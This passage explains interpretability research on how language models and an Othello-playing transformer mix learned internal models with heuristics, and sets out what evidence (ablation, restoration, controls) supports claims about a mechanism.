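The same methods can find heuristics. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) concluded that language models such as Llama 3 and GPT-J do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to particular patterns in the numbers and favour certain answers, and many neurons together produce the result. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) explains that switching these neurons off makes arithmetic much worse but leaves many other abilities largely intact. No single rule would match such a model's scores, so an agent can beat every baseline on a list by following a collection of rules. Some neurons that affected the answers did not fit any heuristic the researchers had identified.

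A network can also combine a model with rules. One transformer learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and decoders can read the position of the pieces from its activations. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes how editing this internal board changes the predicted moves to match, even for positions that no legal game could reach. But *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) cites later work that found the same network also relies on a variety of brittle heuristics. A successful edit therefore shows that a network uses a model, but doesn't rule out that it also uses heuristics.

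*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a stricter standard for claims about a mechanism. Removing the relevant activations should destroy the behaviour, restoring them should bring it back, and replacing the mechanism with a simpler one should preserve the behaviour. The effect should also hold on new examples, and edits to unrelated activations should serve as a control. Even then, the conclusion covers only the kinds of input tested.

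Researchers also have to decide what to look for. A decoder trained to find link weights will not reveal a shortcut that uses something else, just as an incomplete list of heuristics can miss the one an agent uses. Removing the decoded weights partly checks for this, because a network that still answers well without them must have another way of finding the answers.
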